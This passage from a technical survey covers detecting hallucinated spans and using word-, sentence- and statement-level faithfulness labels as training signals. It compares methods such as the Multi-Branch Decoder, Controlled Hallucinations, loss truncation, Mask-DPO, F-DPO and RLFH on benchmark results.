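| GPT-5 with instructions | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
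| o3 with instructions | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| SOPO | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% |

SOPO has the best F-score, yet about a third of the characters it marks are not in any span marked by humans, and it misses 40% of the characters that are. Detecting a hallucination is evidently much easier than locating it, since SOPO's F-score rises to 84.8% when it only has to decide whether a text contains one. The network of Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata had the same difficulty eight years earlier. It could match a sentence to its table, but not the words in the sentence to the entries in the table.

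Part of the gap comes from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. Suppose a person marks "declined by 11.4%" and a detector marks only "11.4%". The detector's span lies entirely within the human one but covers only 5 of its 17 characters, so its F-score is 45%. For training, the shorter span might well be the better label.

Annotators tend to mark more than the smallest wrong part of a text. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), hallucinated spans in RAGTruth have a median length of five tokens, and only 10.5% are a single token long. About 90% of hallucinated tokens are followed by another hallucinated token. This fits Rebuffel and colleagues' rule that words in one statement should share a label, but it also partly reflects annotators' habit of highlighting phrases rather than isolated digits.

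SOPO's 63.3% can't be compared with the figures for the verifier in *BALTO* because they measure performance on different tasks. *Mycelium* (2026) explains that a score for claims depends on how a program splits the text into claims, whereas a score for spans depends on where annotators draw the boundaries.

The human annotations also contain mistakes. Dong and colleagues stop the detector's attempts once it reaches an F-score of 0.6, partly so that it doesn't learn to reproduce those mistakes. Some hallucinations are also hard to spot. In the tests in *RAGTruth*, detectors found a larger share of the evident errors than of the subtle ones.

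A trained detector is also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. In the tests by Huang and Lane, LettuceDetect scored 0.833 on questions from RAGTruth, the collection it had trained on, but only 0.324 on questions without a given source and 0.198 on biographies. GPT-5-mini, with instructions and no special training, scored 0.603, 0.402 and 0.525 on the same three tasks. (These scores are not comparable with those of Dong and colleagues, who give LettuceDetect 64.4% on nearly the same RAGTruth questions.)

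This matters if the labels are to serve as a reward, because training changes the texts that the detector has to judge. A detector may be good at finding the typical errors of older models but then be applied to a generator that has learned to avoid exactly those errors. Verifiers that rely on instructions should be less affected, although GPT-5's low precision shows that they can flag far too much text as unsupported.

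### Paraphrases and inferences

Any method that relies on matching words can label a correct paraphrase as unsupported. The table for the banker Alex Wilmot-Sitwell describes him as president for Europe and emerging markets "(ex-asia)". The reference says "emerging markets excluding asia", which means the same. Rebuffel and colleagues' labels mark "excluding asia" as hallucinated, probably because the table contains "ex-asia" as a single word.

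Counting solves this problem for common paraphrases. "Fencer" accompanies the row "sport: fencing" so often that it should score well. A rare expression that occurs fewer than five times scores zero. Training on these labels would therefore discourage unusual wording as well as unsupported facts.

Numbers are harder still to label, because a correct number may not appear anywhere in the table. A basketball report may give the half-time score, which the writer has to add up from the scores of the first two quarters. Similarly, "double-double" is correct if a player reached ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, which word matching cannot establish. Thomson and Reiter found 23 wrong uses of this term in 60 computer-written reports. Rebuffel and colleagues doubt that their counts would work for tables that consist mainly of numbers.

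In principle, a language model can do the addition or apply the definition, which is its main advantage over counting. Li and colleagues still expect errors in their labels when a claim is only implied, when the evidence is ambiguous, or when checking the claim takes many steps of reasoning.

### False relations between supported words

The counting method, like PARENT, can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false sentence because each of its words has support. It looks for the best row separately for each word. If a model writes "James Harden scored 20 points" when another player scored the 20, the method finds "Harden" in one row and "20" in another, gives both a score of 1, and labels the whole statement as supported. The sum that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata use can also match each word to a different entry, although their word vectors take the surrounding words into account.

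Checking whole claims solves this part of the problem because a verifier compares the complete statement about Harden with the table. But the method must then identify which words make a claim unsupported, and there may be no single right answer.

Thomson and Reiter discuss a sentence in which Lou Williams led his team by "dropping 30 points, six rebounds and seven assists". Those figures belong to another player, Solomon Hill. Changing either the name or all three numbers would correct the sentence. They told their annotators to choose the smallest number of corrections, so the name counts as the error. Even with this rule, the annotators sometimes disagreed. For a sentence about an invented player, "Dwyane Dragic", two annotators assumed it meant Goran Dragic and marked seven errors, while the third assumed it meant Lou Williams and marked nine.

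This ambiguity changes only the error count in evaluation, but in training it determines what the generator learns. A penalty on the name makes the model less likely to mention Williams, while a penalty on the numbers makes it less likely to attribute those figures to him.

The rule of the smallest correction may even penalize the wrong word, because a generator writes from left to right. When it wrote "Lou Williams", nothing was wrong yet, since it could still have continued with something true about him. The sentence became false only with the words that followed, so penalizing those would target the choice that caused the error. The instruction in *BALTO* to mark the smallest wrong part doesn't determine which words to mark, since the name is the shortest correction but each number is also wrong for Williams.

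### Omissions

Labels on words can't show what the text leaves out. "Kian emadi is a cyclist" omits his team and his discipline, but the table supports every word, so all the labels are positive. This is why Li and colleagues also count the claims in each answer.

Sometimes an omission makes a text misleading. In one example from Thomson and Reiter, a report gives Marc Gasol's points for the Grizzlies and then says that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Naming his team would make the sentence accurate, but a label can only apply to words that are already in the text. The annotators marked "Isaiah Thomas added" as the error. The 60 reports contained 51 errors of this kind, and all but one involved a player's name.

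## Word labels summed into one reward, or used in supervised training

If a method labels every word but adds the labels up into a single reward, "british" and "track" receive the same factor, just as they would with BLEU. Supervised training can also use the labels. Its loss already has a separate term for each word of the reference, so a label can change what the model learns from that word without reinforcement learning.

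### The same labels as a reward and as a prediction task

In 2018, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tried both summing word labels into one reward and using them in supervised training. Their matching network labelled each word of Wikipedia abstracts, which averaged 74 tokens, as supported or unsupported. Their generator learned from these abstracts to write several sentences per table.

The reward is a sampled text's unigram precision, the share of its words that are among the reference's supported words. Suppose the labels mark "kian emadi is a track cyclist" as supported in the Emadi reference. If the model writes "kian emadi is a british track cyclist", six of its seven words are supported, so the reward is 0.86. All seven words receive that reward, whether or not they are supported. The baseline varies by position, but it is computed from the model's state before each word, so it can't reflect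 whether that word is supported. The text "kian emadi" would get a reward of 1, because precision doesn't penalize omissions.

In the other version, the model had two tasks at every position: predicting the next word of the reference, and predicting whether that word would be supported. This is called multi-task learning, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}.$$

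Training began with $\lambda = 0.1$, which put most of the weight on the labels, and switched to 0.9 after four epochs (passes through the data). The label term doesn't penalize any word, and the word term is the ordinary likelihood loss, so the model still learns to write "from 1914" after a marriage. But the word and label predictions use the same internal state, so that state has to represent what the table supports. The hope was that this would make the model less inclined to write common phrases.

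Crowd workers revised 200 of the original abstracts to make the test fairer, deleting whatever the infobox didn't support. Other workers ranked five texts for each of the 200 infoboxes by faithfulness and readability, with 1 as the best rank.

| Text | BLEU, original abstracts | BLEU, revised abstracts | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 5.47 | 6.43 | 3.72 |
| Plain model | 13.46 | 35.89 | 3.02 |
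| Trained with the reward | 12.97 | 35.74 | 2.91 |
| Multi-task model | 13.57 | 37.18 | 2.90 |
| Revised abstract | – | – | 2.27 |

The labels improved BLEU only when a multi-task model was trained to predict them. The human rankings don't confirm that this works better than using the labels as a reward, since the two trained models ranked almost the same. The multi-task model ranked significantly better than the plain model, but not significantly better than the reward-trained one.

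Length may explain the disagreement, because BLEU penalizes short texts and the reward-trained model wrote shorter ones, as would be expected from a reward for precision alone. For the singer Dorsey Burnette, the plain model wrote that he had been in a band "from YEAR to YEAR", with placeholders instead of actual years. The reward-trained model left out the band and gave his birthplace, which is in the table. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata note that such omissions are sometimes better than wrong facts, but that in other cases raters preferred the text with more information.

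Both models still made errors. Both changed the first name of the swimmer Aaron Moores to Donald. His table gives his birthplace as Trowbridge, which is in England. The multi-task model described him as English, but the reward-trained model wrote that he was from the United States. The multi-task model wrongly described Kirill Moryganov, a Russian footballer, as English.

This comparison is close to controlled, because both models used the same labels, data and basic network, but their training differed. The multi-task model trained for 20 epochs, while the reward-trained model started from the finished plain model and trained for 35 more with a different optimizer. The two also processed the abstracts in blocks of different sizes, and the reward included a small penalty for each placeholder. Any of these differences could account for a gap of 1.4 BLEU points. The labels were also poor (their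 precision in the later test on WikiBio was no better than random marking), which limits what either method could gain from them.

So the experiment is only weak evidence that summing word labels into one reward wastes them. It can't show how a word-level reward would have performed, since neither model was trained with one.

### Three decoders, switched by the labels

In 2021, Rebuffel and colleagues criticized this reward for losing the detail in the labels. Their model, the Multi-Branch Decoder, is trained without reinforcement learning. It keeps the whole reference as the training target, including unsupported words, but changes which part of the network learns from each word.

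An ordinary table-to-text model has an encoder that reads the table and a decoder that writes the text. The Multi-Branch Decoder has one encoder and three decoders, intended for content, hallucination and fluency. Each decoder is an LSTM that reads the previous word and the relevant part of the table, then updates its own state. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the three states:

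$$d_t = \omega_t^{\text{con}}\, d_t^{\text{con}} + \omega_t^{\text{hal}}\, d_t^{\text{hal}} + \omega_t^{\text{flu}}\, d_t^{\text{flu}}.$$

During training, the label of the next reference word sets the weights of the content, hallucination and fluency decoders. For a supported word such as "track", content and fluency get 0.5 each and hallucination gets 0. For an unsupported word such as "british", hallucination and fluency get 0.5 each and content gets 0, so the content decoder takes no direct part in predicting the word and isn't trained to write it.

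When the model generates a text, it has no labels, so the user chooses fixed weights for the decoders. Lowering the hallucination decoder's weight should make the model write mostly what the content decoder learned. But the fluency decoder may still produce hallucinations, because it is active for every word and so also learns to continue "is a" with a nationality.

The results for several settings show how the weights affect the output:

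| Weights (content, hallucination, fluency) | PARENT F-score | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 55.29 | 80.37 | 44.96 | 38.90 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 56.16 | 79.00 | 46.40 | 41.56 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 53.74 | 72.99 | 45.81 | 42.68 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 36.55 | 53.92 | 32.96 | 22.64 |

Rebuffel and colleagues chose the second row because it had the best F-score. They describe these as validation results, but that row is identical to their test results. The choice is slightly odd for a method meant to reduce hallucination, since the strictest setting has higher precision. PARENT and BLEU both give credit for unsupported words that match the reference, so tuning on either can favour settings that allow some of these words.

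One published example seems to contain such a word. The table for Wayne R. Dynes lists his name, birth date and occupations but no nationality, and the decoder generated "an american professor". The reference also describes him as American.

### Deleting words, or scoring the whole reference

A much simpler way to use the labels is to delete the unsupported words from the references and train an ordinary model on what remains. Rebuffel and colleagues included this as a baseline. The Emadi reference would become "kian emadi is a track cyclist", which is a good sentence. Some other references become fragments, and the model learns to write fragments too. For example, the model described the gymnast Polina Miller with her name, her birth date and the words "is a", followed by a full stop.

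Another baseline, *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020), keeps the references intact and tells the model how unreliable each one is. The method gives every reference a hallucination score between 0 and 1, sorts the scores into five levels, and puts a tag for the level at the start of the table. During training, the model learns what texts at each level look like. To generate a faithful text, the user supplies the tag for the lowest level.

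The simpler version of the score is the share of a reference's distinct words that are missing from the table. Only 3 of the 14 tokens in the Emadi reference ("kian", "emadi" and "track") occur in the table, so its score is 11/14, or 0.79. This score puts a half-correct sentence among the unreliable ones, and the tag doesn't show which half is correct.

The other version compares two models, one that takes the table as input and one that only continues the text. After "is a" in the Emadi reference, the model with the table gives "track" the highest probability, while the model without it spreads its probability over many words, including nationalities. The actual next word, "british", may therefore be more likely under the model without the table, which suggests that the table doesn't support it. The score is the share of tokens that are more likely without the table and are not the top prediction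 of the model with the table. Each word is therefore checked separately, but the generator receives only a tag for the whole text.

This version is better than word overlap at accepting reasonable inferences. One reference calls Ozren Nedoklan "a yugoslav footballer and manager", but his table has no row for occupation. Word overlap gives the sentence a high hallucination score, but the comparison of models gives it zero because the names of his clubs and the row for his years as a manager make both occupations predictable.

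Fillippova had people rate texts for 200 WikiBio tables. Here "faithful" excludes texts rated only mostly faithful.

| Model | Fluent | Faithful | Table entries mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 90% | 51% | 4.5 |
| Tag from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 4.3 |
| Tag from comparing two models | 96% | 66% | 4.5 |

An increase of 15 to 25 points is large for a method that adds one tag to the input, and the version that compares models improved without mentioning less of the table. Even information about whole texts can evidently remove many hallucinations. Discarding references worked less well. A model trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest overlap scores had a BLEU of 31.9 and a PARENT recall of 37.7, compared with 41.0 and 42.0 for the ordinary model.

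### Results on WikiBio

Rebuffel and colleagues compared their decoder with these alternatives on WikiBio. The last two columns are the share of words that their own labels mark as unsupported and the average length in words.

| Model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | Words marked unsupported | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | 41.77 | 79.75 | 45.02 | 4.20% | 13.8 |
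| Unsupported words deleted | 34.66 | 80.90 | 42.48 | 0.74% | 12.0 |
| Tag from word overlap | 36.50 | 79.50 | 40.50 | – | – |
| Multi-Branch Decoder | 41.56 | 79.00 | 46.40 | 1.43% | 14.6 |

The Multi-Branch Decoder cut the share of marked words by two thirds compared with the ordinary decoder and produced slightly longer texts. Deleting words reduced the share further but shortened the texts and lowered BLEU by seven points.

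Annotators then rated texts for 300 tables and judged 86.1% of those from the model trained on shortened references to be factual, compared with 76.6% for the Multi-Branch Decoder and 32.0% for the references. More of the Multi-Branch Decoder's texts were fluent or mostly fluent (99.6% against 93.5%), and they mentioned more rows of the table (4.46 against 4.07). Its advantage over the cruder method of shortening references is that it omits much less information. An earlier model with a higher BLEU score (45.14) mentioned about as many rows, but only 55.0% of its texts were factual.

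The annotators didn't rate the ordinary decoder or the tagged model on this dataset. The evidence that the Multi-Branch Decoder improves on the ordinary decoder is a drop in marked words, and the marks come from the same labels that were used to train it. Those labels miss about two fifths of unsupported words. If the model learned to avoid only the errors that the labels mark, its measured rate of unsupported words would fall much further than its true rate.

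The human ratings suggest that this matters. The labels mark 1.43% of words, and the texts average 14.6 words, so there is about one marked word for every five texts. The labels therefore flag at most 21% of the texts, and the true figure must be lower because errors usually cover several words. The annotators found that 23.4% of the texts weren't fully factual. PARENT precision doesn't confirm the improvement either. It is slightly lower than for the ordinary decoder, though this may be partly because the model stopped copying unsupported words from the references.

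The comparison with the tagged model also favours word labels less than it appears to. Rebuffel and colleagues attribute the tagged model's low recall to its use of one value for a whole text. But its figures in the table are almost identical to those in *Controlled Hallucinations*, where the ordinary model had a recall of 42.0, compared with 45.02 in the table. Relative to that weaker model, the tag raised precision by 3.6 points and lowered recall by 1.1. The tagged model in the table also used word overlap, which had somewhat reduced coverage in the earlier human ratings, rather than the version that had not reduced it.

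Another missing baseline is PARENTing, the single-reward method from 2020. On the same dataset, Rebuffel and colleagues reported a PARENT F-score of 56.72 for it, slightly above the Multi-Branch Decoder's 56.16. Training directly on PARENT favors PARENTing on this score, but the Multi-Branch Decoder's settings were also tuned on it. In separate human evaluations, 72.6% of the PARENTing texts and 76.6% of the Multi-Branch texts were factual. The references scored almost the same in both evaluations, so the standards were probably similar. But a four-point difference between samples of 100 and 300 tables could easily be chance. The WikiBio results are therefore no clear evidence that word labels in supervised training beat one well-chosen reward.

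There is better evidence that label quality matters. When Rebuffel and colleagues trained the same three-decoder network with the 2018 labels instead of their own, BLEU fell from 40.5 to 32.2 and PARENT recall fell from 45.0 to 39.3. Because the network was the same size in both cases, the Multi-Branch Decoder is unlikely to benefit only from being larger (55 million parameters instead of 41 million).

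### A harder test on ToTTo

ToTTo is another dataset of Wikipedia tables, with about 121,000 training examples. Its creators paired each table with a sentence from the same page, highlighted the cells that the sentence expresses, and had annotators remove unsupported content from the sentence. Rebuffel and colleagues deliberately trained on the original sentences and gave the models only the highlighted cells. These sentences are more varied than the openings of biographies, and many refer to something earlier on the page.

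| Model | BLEU | PARENT F-score | Fluent or mostly fluent | No factual error | At most one error | Cells mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | 21.27 | 29.71 | 55.9% | 20.6% | 53.0% | 2.82 |
| Unsupported words deleted | 19.48 | 27.18 | 29.4% | 50.0% | 70.6% | 2.71 |
| Tag from word overlap | 17.06 | 29.38 | 61.7% | 32.4% | 61.8% | 2.73 |
| Multi-Branch Decoder | 18.35 | 28.25 | 91.2% | 55.9% | 85.3% | 3.61 |

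Human raters preferred the Multi-Branch Decoder on every measure, here over both the ordinary decoder and the tagged model. The ordinary decoder scored higher than the Multi-Branch Decoder on both BLEU and PARENT, but the human ratings are more trustworthy because text that is hardly a sentence can still score well on automatic metrics. For example, the tagged model reached a PARENT precision of 77.64, far above the others, by copying cells. From a table about a voltage regulator with an output range of 1.25 to 37, it produced "Output voltage range 1.25 - 37 - 37."

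Deleting unsupported words from the references did the most damage here. This method's share of error-free texts was close to the Multi-Branch Decoder's, but fewer than a third of the texts it produced were even mostly fluent. In noisy sentences, the unsupported words are often ones the grammar needs, such as the subject. The Multi-Branch Decoder can still learn sentence structure from these references because its fluency decoder trains on every word.

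The sample may have been very small, since all the percentages in these ratings are multiples of 1/34, as they would be if annotators had rated 34 texts per model. In that case, the lead in error-free texts is two texts over deletion, eight over the tag and twelve over the ordinary decoder. Only the lead over the ordinary decoder is clearly more than chance, but the lead in fluency is large against all three. The ToTTo results therefore support the claim that switching decoders preserves readable text better than deletion and, more tentatively, the claim that word labels are better than one score per text.

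### Word losses that decide whether to skip a whole example

Researchers working on language models that summarize or simplify text have also used information about single words to make decisions about whole texts. Loss truncation, a method from 2020, skips the training examples on which the model has the highest loss, such as the top fifth. The method is based on the assumption that references with unsupported content are harder to predict, so skipping high-loss examples will remove most of the noise.

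Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested this assumption on five datasets. After one epoch, references with unsupported names, dates or numbers had a higher average loss than the others, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. Most words in a reference are neither names nor numbers, so averaging over all of them hides much of the difference. In Cochrane, a collection of medical abstracts with plain-language summaries, the average loss was 1.59 for unsupported names and numbers and 0.33 for supported ones. Across whole references, the averages were closer, at 0.65 and 0.44.

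They therefore added up only the losses of names, dates and numbers, and skipped an example if this sum was too high. On Cochrane, the share of outputs containing a name or number missing from the source fell to 20.6%, compared with 42.7% for ordinary loss truncation. But the ROUGE score also fell, from 37.6 to 21.8. Summing the losses may be part of the reason, since a reference with many correct names can exceed the cutoff as easily as one with a single invented name.

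The method also reduced hallucinations on another human-written dataset but did worse than ordinary truncation on the other three. On XSum, supported names and numbers had a higher average loss than unsupported ones (1.35 against 0.95), the opposite of what the method assumes, so loss is evidently an unreliable substitute for checking the source.

Flores and Cohan also checked the source directly by looking for names and numbers that didn't occur in it. They compared deleting only the sentences that contained them with deleting the whole example. For CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles whose summaries have several sentences, the difference was striking:

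| Training data | Examples left | Outputs with an unsupported name or number | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 287,113 | 68.1% | 29.9 |
| Whole examples deleted | 187,465 | 66.7% | 30.4 |
| Single sentences deleted | 285,160 | 32.0% | 34.5 |

Deleting whole sentences avoids the fragments that deleting words produces, but it only works when a reference has several sentences. XSum summaries have just one, so deleting sentences removes nearly the same examples as deleting whole examples, and the results are nearly the same. Even with longer summaries, deleting sentences wasn't always better. On Cochrane, deleting whole examples left only 245 of 3,568 but led to somewhat fewer hallucinations than deleting sentences (37.1% against 42.1%).

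These checks cover only names, numbers and similar items. A summary that states a false connection between two correct names would pass, whether it is a training example or an output.

### Masking sentences in preference training

Preference training creates a similar problem with mixed texts. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), let $y^+$ be the better answer of a pair and $y^-$ the worse one. For each answer, let $R(y)$ be the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The loss for a pair is

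$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta R(y^+) - \beta R(y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. Since $R(y)$ is a sum over the sentences of an answer, every sentence in the better answer is pushed up and every sentence in the worse one is pushed down.

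*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the terms that push in the wrong direction. It sums over only the correct sentences in the better answer and only the wrong sentences in the worse one. For example, if the better answer has four correct sentences out of five and the worse answer has two out of five, ordinary DPO would raise the probability of one wrong sentence and lower that of two correct ones. Mask-DPO leaves out these three sentences and trains on the other seven.

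The argument that undeserved increases and decreases in probability cancel on average is weaker for DPO than for policy gradients, because it relies on fresh samples from the current model, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. If the preferred answer in a pair contains a wrong sentence, training keeps raising that sentence's probability, and no new samples correct this.

To build the pairs, Gu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer about 8,000 factual questions several times each. Another model, ANAH-v2, judged every sentence, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed a pair. The answers came from the model's memory, so the experiment concerns factuality rather than faithfulness. The test used 177 questions on topics not covered in training. ANAH-v2 counted correct and wrong sentences, and a different checker, FactScore, measured the share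 of correct facts.

| Training | Correct sentences | Wrong sentences | Share correct | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Ordinary DPO achieved about two thirds of the improvement on both measures, and masking added the rest. The comparison is well controlled, since the two methods differ only in the mask. With ordinary DPO, the model wrote slightly fewer correct sentences than before training, while with the mask it wrote about a hundred more. This would be expected if ordinary DPO had also taught the model to avoid correct sentences from the worse answers.

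ANAH-v2 chose and masked the training data and then graded the results, so the 77.5% probably overstates the gain. On FactScore, which was not used in training, masking added a modest 2.1 points rather than 9.1.

The source of the answers mattered more than the mask. When Gu and colleagues kept the mask but took the pairs from another model, only 59.4% of sentences were correct. When Llama wrote the better answers with a reference document in the prompt and the worse ones without it, the share fell to 39.4%, lower than for the untrained model. Those better answers were presumably more accurate, but they contained facts the model might not have been able to recall without the document.

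Mask-DPO also reduced the amount of information in some answers. In biographies, a kind of text it hadn't trained on, the average number of wrong facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, a DPO method without masks, averaged 15.9 correct facts and had nearly the same FactScore (38.0%, against 39.4% for Mask-DPO). Whether Mask-DPO is better for biographies depends on how much a missing fact matters compared with a wrong one.

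### Errors that remain in the context

Mask-DPO drops a masked sentence's own term from the loss but leaves the sentence in the text. If the second sentence of the preferred answer is wrong, Mask-DPO still trains the model to continue from it with the third sentence. The model may therefore learn to continue smoothly from an error.

Experiments with image captions suggest that such context matters. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, found that models mention more objects that aren't in the image as a caption goes on. When the researchers removed these mentions from the second sentence, later sentences contained fewer of them.

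Their training method, SENTINEL, therefore compares single sentences that follow the same error-free beginning. The model proposes several next sentences, and two object detectors check whether the objects in them are in the image. A sentence with only objects that are in the image becomes the better option, and one with an object that both detectors fail to find becomes the worse option. The method then adds a correct sentence to the beginning and repeats. SENTINEL reduced hallucinated objects by about 92% and 65% on two benchmarks. Objects in a picture are easier to check than most claims in a text, so the size of these gains may not carry over. But the method avoids training on text that follows an error, which a mask alone can't do.

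### One label per answer in preference training

Simpler labels can also work well in preference training. F-DPO, the method Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, uses one yes-or-no factuality label per answer. Preference data often contain pairs in which people or models preferred a confident false answer to a plain correct one, and F-DPO swaps the answers in these pairs. When only the worse answer is hallucinated, it also subtracts a constant from $R(y^+) - R(y^-)$, so the model has to favour the factual answer by a much larger margin before the loss becomes small.

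On Qwen3-8B, F-DPO reduced the share of answers with noticeable factual errors from 42.4% to 8.4%, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 30.2%. On Qwen2-7B, ordinary DPO raised the share from 18.2% to 23.8%, while F-DPO reduced it to 8.2%. F-DPO improved on the untrained model in all seven cases except the small Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and judged the results, so these figures have the same weakness as those from ANAH-v2. Chaduvula and colleagues didn't compare F-DPO with Mask-DPO, so their results don't show that sentence labels are unnecessary.

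Part of the training data may also have given F-DPO a finer signal than its labels provide. To obtain more hallucinated answers, Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model insert plausible false claims into correct answers. If an altered answer is paired with its original, the two are identical up to the first inserted claim. The words before that point contribute equally to $R(y^+)$ and $R(y^-)$ and cancel in the difference, so the update begins at the first false word even though nobody has labelled it.

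## Rewards for single sentences, reasoning steps and statements

Reinforcement learning can give different parts of one text different values, much as Mask-DPO does in preference training. Several methods do this by scoring sentences, reasoning steps or single statements, which are larger than words and easier to check. Some methods treat a score as a reward that is also credited to earlier words, while others use it directly in the update for the words it describes.

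### Rewards flow back to earlier words, advantages don't

In ordinary policy gradient methods, a word's advantage depends on its return, the sum of all rewards from that word to the end of the text:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k, \qquad A_t = G_t - b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is the return one would expect before word $t$. A penalty on word 50 therefore also counts against words 1 to 49, but not against word 51. Other methods skip the sum and use the score of a word, or of the unit it belongs to, as its advantage.

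As the earlier example of "born" showed, the difference matters when an early word forces a later error. Suppose a model is describing Kian Emadi, whose table has no birth date, and has written "he was". Half the time it continues with "born in" and a year, and half the time with "a track cyclist". Any year gets a score of −1 and every other word gets 0. The expected return is then −0.5 after "he was" and −1 after "he was born". If the model writes "he was born in 1992", the two approaches give these advantages:

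| Word | Return | Expected return before the word | Advantage from the return | Advantage set directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| in | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1992 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With returns, "born" gets the whole penalty because it commits the model to giving a year. The year itself gets zero, since any other year would have led to the same penalty. When the model writes "a track cyclist" instead, "a" gets +0.5, so training makes the model more likely to mention cycling.

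With direct advantages, "born" receives no penalty. The year receives −1, but so would any other year. By the identity that justifies baselines, equal penalties on all possible next words average out to zero. The model therefore keeps writing "born in" followed by a year, unless it sometimes continues with unpenalized words such as "an unknown year", which training would then favor. A real network shares parameters between positions, so the penalty on the year may also affect "born", but it isn't aimed at that word.

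Scoring a larger unit solves this problem. If all the words of a sentence share its score, "born" gets the same penalty as the year. But the correct words in the sentence are penalized too, and the penalty still doesn't reach a choice made in an earlier sentence.

Direct advantages are less noisy than ordinary returns. In the earlier toy case of 101 independent words, one reward for the whole text required 4.3 times as many samples as a separate reward for each word. Word rewards with ordinary returns still require 4.3 times as many samples for the first word, because the 100 words after it all add noise. The factor falls to 1 for the last word and averages about 2.7.

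PPO usually uses a compromise called generalized advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \lambda^{k-t}\,\delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = r_k + V_{k+1} - V_k.$$

Here $V_k$ is the value model's estimate of the return before word $k$, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the estimates are right, $\delta$ is −0.5 for "born" and zero for the words after it, so "born" gets the full penalty whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the value model has learned nothing and always estimates zero, a penalty on word $k$ is multiplied by $\lambda^{k-t}$ when it is applied to an earlier word $t$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, "born" gets 90% of the penalty on the year, a word 20 places before the year gets 36%, and a word 100 places before it gets 0.6%.

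### Fine-grained human feedback

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) is an early example of rewards for parts of a text. It gives two reasons for using them: one overall reward is a sparse signal for a long text, and people find it hard to compare two outputs reliably when each contains a different mixture of errors. Marking errors by place and type shows which part of a text has which problem.

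The method uses separate reward models for different types of error, and these score passages of different lengths. A false statement can lower the reward for the sentence that contains it, but missing information can only lower the reward for the whole answer. These separate rewards worked better than one overall reward.

This kind of feedback differs from an overall preference both in what people judge and in where the reward is applied. To measure the effect of reward placement alone, an experiment has to keep the judgements the same and change only where the rewards are applied.

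### RLFH and the price of a false statement

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tests a method called RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination). The model answers a question from memory and then judges its own answer. It splits the answer into sentences and the sentences into statements, and compares each statement with passages from Wikipedia. It labels the statement as correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong, where "vague" means that the passages don't show whether the statement is true. It also rates how useful the statement is for the question, from 1 to 5.

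Two functions with hand-chosen values, $f$ for truth and $g$ for usefulness, turn these judgements into numbers. Each statement gets a truth reward and each sentence gets an informativeness reward:

$$r_{\text{truth}} = f \cdot |g|, \qquad r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\, \log\Big(1 + \max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum g\big)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the statements in the sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $f$ is 0.2 for a correct statement, −1.8 for a vague one and −2.2 for a wrong one. A statement with a usefulness rating of 3 has $g = 0.8$, so it earns 0.16 if it is correct and loses 1.76 if it is wrong. One false statement thus cancels out eleven true ones. A vague statement costs nearly as much as a false one, which brings the reward close to faithfulness in the strict sense.

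To keep the model from saying almost nothing, the informativeness reward gives 0.71 to a sentence with one statement rated 3, whether or not the statement is true. With both rewards combined, the statement is worth including if it has at least a 55% chance of being correct. A second statement of the same kind adds only 0.44 to the informativeness reward, so it needs a 69% chance, and a third needs 75%. A sentence with one true but useless statement lowers the total reward by about 0.1, which discourages padding.

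These thresholds depend entirely on the hand-chosen values. Wen and colleagues chose different values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the same calculation gives a first threshold of 37%.

RLFH assigns rewards to tokens rather than setting their advantages directly. A program finds the words of each statement in the answer and places the truth reward on the last token of the statement. PPO, with $\lambda = 0.95$, then passes the reward back to earlier tokens. If the statement "he was born in 1992" is false, the program places the penalty on the year, and PPO also passes it back to "born".

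Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested on new HotpotQA questions, questions from SQuADv2 and biographies. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, calculated the FactScore of the answers. For Llama, the average FactScore over the three tests rose from 0.639 to 0.686, compared with 0.645 for a DPO baseline that used factuality preferences between whole answers.

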